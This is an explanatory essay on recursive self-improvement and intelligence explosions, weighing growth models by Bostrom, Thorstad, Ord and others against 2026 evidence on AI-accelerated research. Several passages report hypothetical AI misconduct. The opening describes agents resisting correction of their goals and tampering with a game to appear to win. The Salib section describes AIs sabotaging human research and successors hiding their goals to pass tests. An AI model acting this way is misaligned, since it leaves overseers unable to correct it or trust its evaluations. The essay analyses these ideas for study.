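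A realistic agent can also preserve its goal when its designers want the goal to change. If they made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built the agent to learn its values gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because its present utility function gives it no reason to adopt a different one later. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that the agent appears to win.

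### An AI that would rather not

Unlike Everitt and colleagues' agent, a language model that trains a successor can't look up what the successor's goal will be, and it may not be able to identify its own. This uncertainty underlies Salib's worry, in a paper first posted in May 2023, that an AI has reason to fear its improved successor. He uses words like "reason" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would behave.

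People who build a more capable AI face the same problem. An AI's apparent advantage over them is that it could simply copy its goal, and Salib gives several reasons why this might fail:

- If the goal is to maximize the paperclips that it makes itself, a copy with the same goal is a competitor.
- Two systems could share a single reward signal, but training doesn't reliably give a system the goal that the signal rewards. In one experiment, an AI received rewards for opening chests, which required keys, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.
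- An AI's real goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret, so it can't find them and copy them across.

Salib gives the example of an AI that training has taught to value bending metal into paperclips. Its successor might discover that casting them is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would be better by the original reward signal but a dangerous failure by the first AI's actual goal.

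On this account, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and giving a successor the goals it wants. Salib expects recognising the danger to come first, because most people can follow the argument, far fewer can do AI research, and nobody has worked out how to give a more capable system the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. He suggests that they might even sabotage human research to stop anyone from building something more powerful.

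When Salib posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, readers replied that many improvements don't involve a new mind. An AI could run on faster processors, gather better information, build narrow tools, or make copies that it deletes after each task. It could also change itself in small steps, keep backups, and undo anything that went wrong. The solver's rewrite is one of these safer options, since it only lets the solver do the same calculation using fewer resources.

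Salib agreed that such changes carry less risk but thought they were less likely to transform what the AI could do. He also answered that a modified system with a new goal wouldn't want anyone to restore the old one. That answer is good if the modified system is in charge, but weaker if the old version, like a laboratory, keeps control until the new one has passed its tests. Even then, a successor that concealed its goal might pass them.

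*If Anyone Builds It* takes the traditional position, which is also Omohundro's. According to its supplementary page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, AIs that can improve themselves probably will.

Both sides underestimate how much the size of the possible gain matters. The chess engine needed about a 72% chance that its successor would share its goal, because a successor that did would score only 900 points to the engine's 650. If the successor could score a hundred times as many points as the engine, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. So an optimiser whose fixed goal has no upper limit might accept a very low chance that its successor would share that goal, if the improvement were large enough. But an AI whose goal is to make exactly 1,000 paperclips, and which is already 99% sure of making them, has almost nothing to gain and should refuse nearly any risk to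 its goal.

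## If improvement feeds on itself, does an unlimited rise follow?

Even an AI that accepts the risks of rewriting itself may gain less from each rewrite than from the one before. Walsh expects this, because AI researchers have usually found the easy improvements first and then struggled. In his example, each gain is half the last, so the system keeps improving forever but never gets beyond doubling its intelligence. The limit depends on the first gain. A system that starts at 100 approaches 200 if its first gain is 50, 300 if it is 100, and 10,100 if it is 5,000.

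Shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling, though. If the gains are 50, then a half of 50, a third of 50, a quarter of 50 and so on, the total rises without limit, but very slowly. The system needs 227 rounds to add 300 points and 91,380 rounds to add 600. So a critic who shows that returns on improvement diminish still has to show how fast they diminish.

### One exponent

Many models of an intelligence explosion express this with a single equation:

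dA/dt = k × A^r.

A is the system's capability, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the initial speed. The exponent r determines how strongly the growth depends on the capability already reached. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, three values of r give these results:

| Years | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
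| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 50 | 12.3 | 148 | no value |

With r at ½, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. With r at 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. With r at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into ten years. For any r above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. After one year, the three curves differ by less than 1%.

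Walsh points out that many people who predict a technological singularity claim only exponential growth. That may be too slow for what they have in mind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years.

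Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which in effect means that r is at least 1. If every generation improves on the last by the same percentage and takes the same time, growth is exponential.

Bostrom made a stronger claim in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the rate of growth as a fraction:

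rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort may grow in proportion to its intelligence. The result then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

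| Recalcitrance | Exponent r | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 0 | Linear |
| Stays constant | 1 | Exponential |
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 2 | Infinite in finite time |

The first row comes from *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), in which the critic Sebastian Benthall says that Bostrom doesn't mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. Bostrom's own model uses the last row, where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

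### What Moore's law shows

Bostrom supported the last row with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He asked readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while people put roughly constant effort into it. The same effort then adds twice as much once the system is twice as capable, so recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

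Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. He cites an economic study that found semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The industry sustained the doublings only by spending vastly more on research.

That figure alone doesn't refute Bostrom. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors grew more than two-million-fold over the same period. The research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold, but the effort behind each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Whether recalcitrance rose or fell therefore depends on whether a unit of intelligence corresponds to a doubling or to a transistor.

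Thorstad argues more convincingly that intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to hardware improvements. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey that found exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

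For chess and Go, however, the survey measured performance in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a steady rise in Elo is also an exponential rise in a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent, because every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. So the evidence from games is weaker than it looks, although the general doubt about equating intelligence with hardware remains reasonable.

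This dispute is about how the world works. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He rejects the explosion because he doesn't believe the growth rates. If one person thinks r is 0.8 and another thinks it is 1.2, they understand the claim the same way but disagree about whether it is true.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

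Thorstad doubts the growth rates mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

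As Thorstad says, replacing human researchers with machines doesn't replenish the supply of easy discoveries, but it could add a great many researchers. Semiconductor researchers became 18 times less productive, but chips kept improving because companies kept paying for more research. Companies can't keep multiplying their human staff indefinitely, but in a self-improving system each advance would also increase the supply of research.

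Ord shows how the two effects combine, using a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be an AI's efficiency, so that doubling A lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The exponent is then:

r = 1 + λ − β.

Lambda (λ) measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. It is at most 1, and usually lower because they duplicate some of each other's work. Beta (β) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and growth speeds up. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and growth slows down.

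Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Thorstad's figures are evidence that β is above zero, but growth speeds up whenever λ is larger than β. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement. The equation already includes that compounding, but it treats λ and β as constants, and β could rise sharply as the remaining ideas run out.

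Bottlenecks could also change the exponent over time. Suppose people spend 90 days of a research project writing code and analysing results, and ten days waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the coding and analysis a thousand times faster, the project takes just over ten days. Another thousandfold speed-up would save only about two hours, because the experiments would still take ten days. Thorstad expects that some step will be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories or generating electricity.

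He adds that hardware progress is approaching physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Walsh mentions a limit that better hardware can't remove. For some problems, the work grows exponentially with their size. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items.

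These limits may not stop improvement soon, but they make it unsafe to assume that an exponent measured today will stay the same while capability grows by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad makes the same point in his best objection to Chalmers, whose main example was Alan Turing's contribution to the computer. At most, that example shows large returns on design ability at one moment, before anyone had used up the easy ideas.

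### How long a generation takes

The rate equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a system benefited from each advance immediately. But researchers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord's main result shows how much this delay matters.

Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. The first takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into 12 months, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12. Now suppose that no generation can take less than one month:

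| Generation | Capability | Finished, without a floor | Finished, with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 | 9 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 8 | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 16 | 11.25 months | 11.5 months |
| 5 | 32 | 11.6 months | 12.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11.99 months | 17.5 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 12 months | 27.5 months |

The floor turns the curve into an ordinary exponential that doubles every month. Without it, the twentieth generation would have to train and test its successor in about 15 seconds, and the twenty-first in half that time.

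Larger gains can't make up for the floor. Even if each system squared the capability of the last, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000, only a finite number of generations would fit into any period, and each would be finite. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum, so they must approach zero quickly enough.
- The gains have an infinite sum, so capability has no ceiling.

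Generation times of 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months (six months divided by the number of the generation) also approach zero, but too slowly for a singularity, because their sum has no limit. If the times shrink fast enough, even a fixed gain each round will produce one. A singularity therefore depends much more on how quickly a system can complete each round than on how much it gains.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and developing better ways to train models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but if the model stays the same, the gains from rewriting that software will probably run out soon.

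He therefore considers a different pattern plausible. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time stops falling, growth continues exponentially at this much higher rate until capability approaches some ceiling and levels off. For a while, this curve would look like the start of a singularity.

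World population also seemed to be growing without limit for much of the twentieth century. Thorstad recounts that researchers in 1960 fitted a hyperbolic curve to its growth and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. People can't have children at ever shorter intervals, so the model was bound to fail before then. He cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

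Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. Proponents use these curves to describe part of the rise, so his theorem doesn't refute them. It does show that faster-than-exponential growth needn't lead to a singularity. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, capability would eventually outgrow any exponential but still be finite on any date.

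### What rewriting can't supply

Benthall asks what a machine could gain by modifying only itself. He concentrates on prediction, because almost every goal requires it, and uses Bayes's rule for updating beliefs:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the probability that the machine gives a hypothesis before seeing the data D, and P(H | D) is the probability it should give the hypothesis afterwards. Benthall finds four ways to predict better:

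- Calculate the answer more accurately. The limit is a perfectly accurate calculation.
- Calculate it faster. The limit is the speed of the hardware.
- Start with better prior beliefs. The machine can't choose these intelligently, because any good reason to change them would have to come from data.
- Get better data. There is no known limit, but the machine has to get the data from the world.

For example, if the existing data don't show whether a new drug prolongs life, a machine can't find out by rewriting itself. Somebody has to give the drug to patients and wait. Benthall concludes that a self-improving system would soon need better hardware and data, whose availability depends on its surroundings. If these became harder to get as the system improved, recalcitrance would rise and growth could become linear.

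He admits that the argument isn't decisive, because it shows that the first two kinds of improvement have limits but not that existing systems are near them. A system might learn far more from the data it already has. In a game such as Go, a program can generate as much new data as it needs by playing against itself.

The argument is stronger outside such games. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common inference that superintelligence in every domain would arrive shortly after AI takes over AI research. An automated laboratory can test a faster training method many times a day, but it can't learn as quickly which business strategies or medical treatments work over ten years.

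### Levelling off at a dangerous height

Yudkowsky replied to doubts of this kind in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He identified the central question as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more thinking a system gets by using its thinking to build better minds. Part of his evidence came from human evolution. Natural selection didn't become smarter while it shaped our ancestors' brains, yet their abilities kept growing over millions of years. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance doesn't seem to have risen steeply between apes and people.

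This evidence concerns a different relationship from Thorstad's. The figures on drugs and chips show how hard the next discovery is for researchers who stay about as intelligent as before. Human evolution suggests how much a better brain adds to ability. An intelligence explosion depends on both, and neither kind of evidence covers minds far above the human level. Yudkowsky proposed that each side state its assumptions about returns as precise curves and say which ones history had already ruled out. That would be a sensible way to settle a factual dispute, but it would not help if recursive self-improvement were a category error.

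His objection to "bounded, therefore harmless" also applies to growth curves. Gains halve each time in Walsh's series, but a system that starts at 100 and first gains 5,000 still approaches a ceiling of about 10,100. If those numbers measured a laboratory's output, the laboratory would end up doing a century of research every year. Ord similarly warns that a constant tenfold speed-up, even without an explosion, would pack a decade of human progress into each year. People might have too little time to develop safeguards or learn from the failures of weaker systems.

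Thorstad replies that without an explosion, arguments for an AI catastrophe need more support. Slower growth gives rivals time to catch up and governments time to react. It also makes it harder to assume that one system would become powerful enough to control everyone else. This seems right if progress takes decades, but much less so if it merely takes three years instead of three weeks.

### Is AI progress speeding itself up?

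Some leaders of AI companies think the loop has started. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

Whether he is right depends partly on how people define recursive self-improvement. Some use the term for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development, while others require growth faster than exponential, or a process that runs without people (METR, 2026). Under the first definition, the loop has clearly begun, since AI writes code for its successors. A more useful question is whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

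Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to answer this with a rough calculation. They ask when progress would speed up even if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. Suppose that a laboratory's new model scores one point higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The loop then has three links:

1. The better model raises the laboratory's effective research effort by some percentage.
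2. The extra effort produces better algorithms, which need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation treats 15% more effort as worth about 15% more efficiency.
3. Greater efficiency has the same effect as more computing power. On Epoch's data, an extra 15% is worth about one point on the index.

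So if each point raises research effort by 15%, every point leads to about one more. Above 15%, progress would accelerate by itself.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold increase.

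At 9%, one extra point would lead to roughly 0.6 of a point in the next round, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points including the first. The feedback is real but shrinks with each round, much as in Walsh's series. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

The calculation could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity and is very likely too high. But an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the most recent ones. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

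The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency rises range from about threefold to tenfold a year, partly because they measure different things. If the tenfold figure is right and nothing else changes, the threshold would drop to about 7% a point, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up.

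Even a loop that crosses the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until it has little left to improve there. For example, if software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, even a far more intelligent AI can at most double that. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to show their full benefit. And AI could get much better at coding and other easily checked tasks but not at work in the rest of the economy.

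Some evidence suggests that the easy gains run out. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The comparison fits the common observation that agents contribute to research mainly by finding the easy improvements. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contributors had already put a great deal of work into the task before the test, and that the contest achieved a 33-fold speed-up through 82 improvements. Each further 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. The task was hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements, but a self-improving system would eventually have to work under the same conditions.

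Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks progress may have begun to accelerate but says it is too early to tell. The strongest sign of acceleration was Claude Mythos Preview, a single model that may owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in training compute. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), considers the results on OpenAI's real research tasks flat. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports no sustained twofold speed-up.

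None of this rules out a later acceleration. In the METR note, two of the economists behind the calculation list possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Better models could also speed up progress by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips. Political resistance could slow it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

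AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their spending on human researchers, experiments and AI labour, along with direct measures of how much AI contributes to research. Ord wants them to report generation times, but he warns that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth is heading for a singularity. An exponent above 1 this year would be evidence that progress is accelerating, but the exponent could fall below 1 before the next model is ready.
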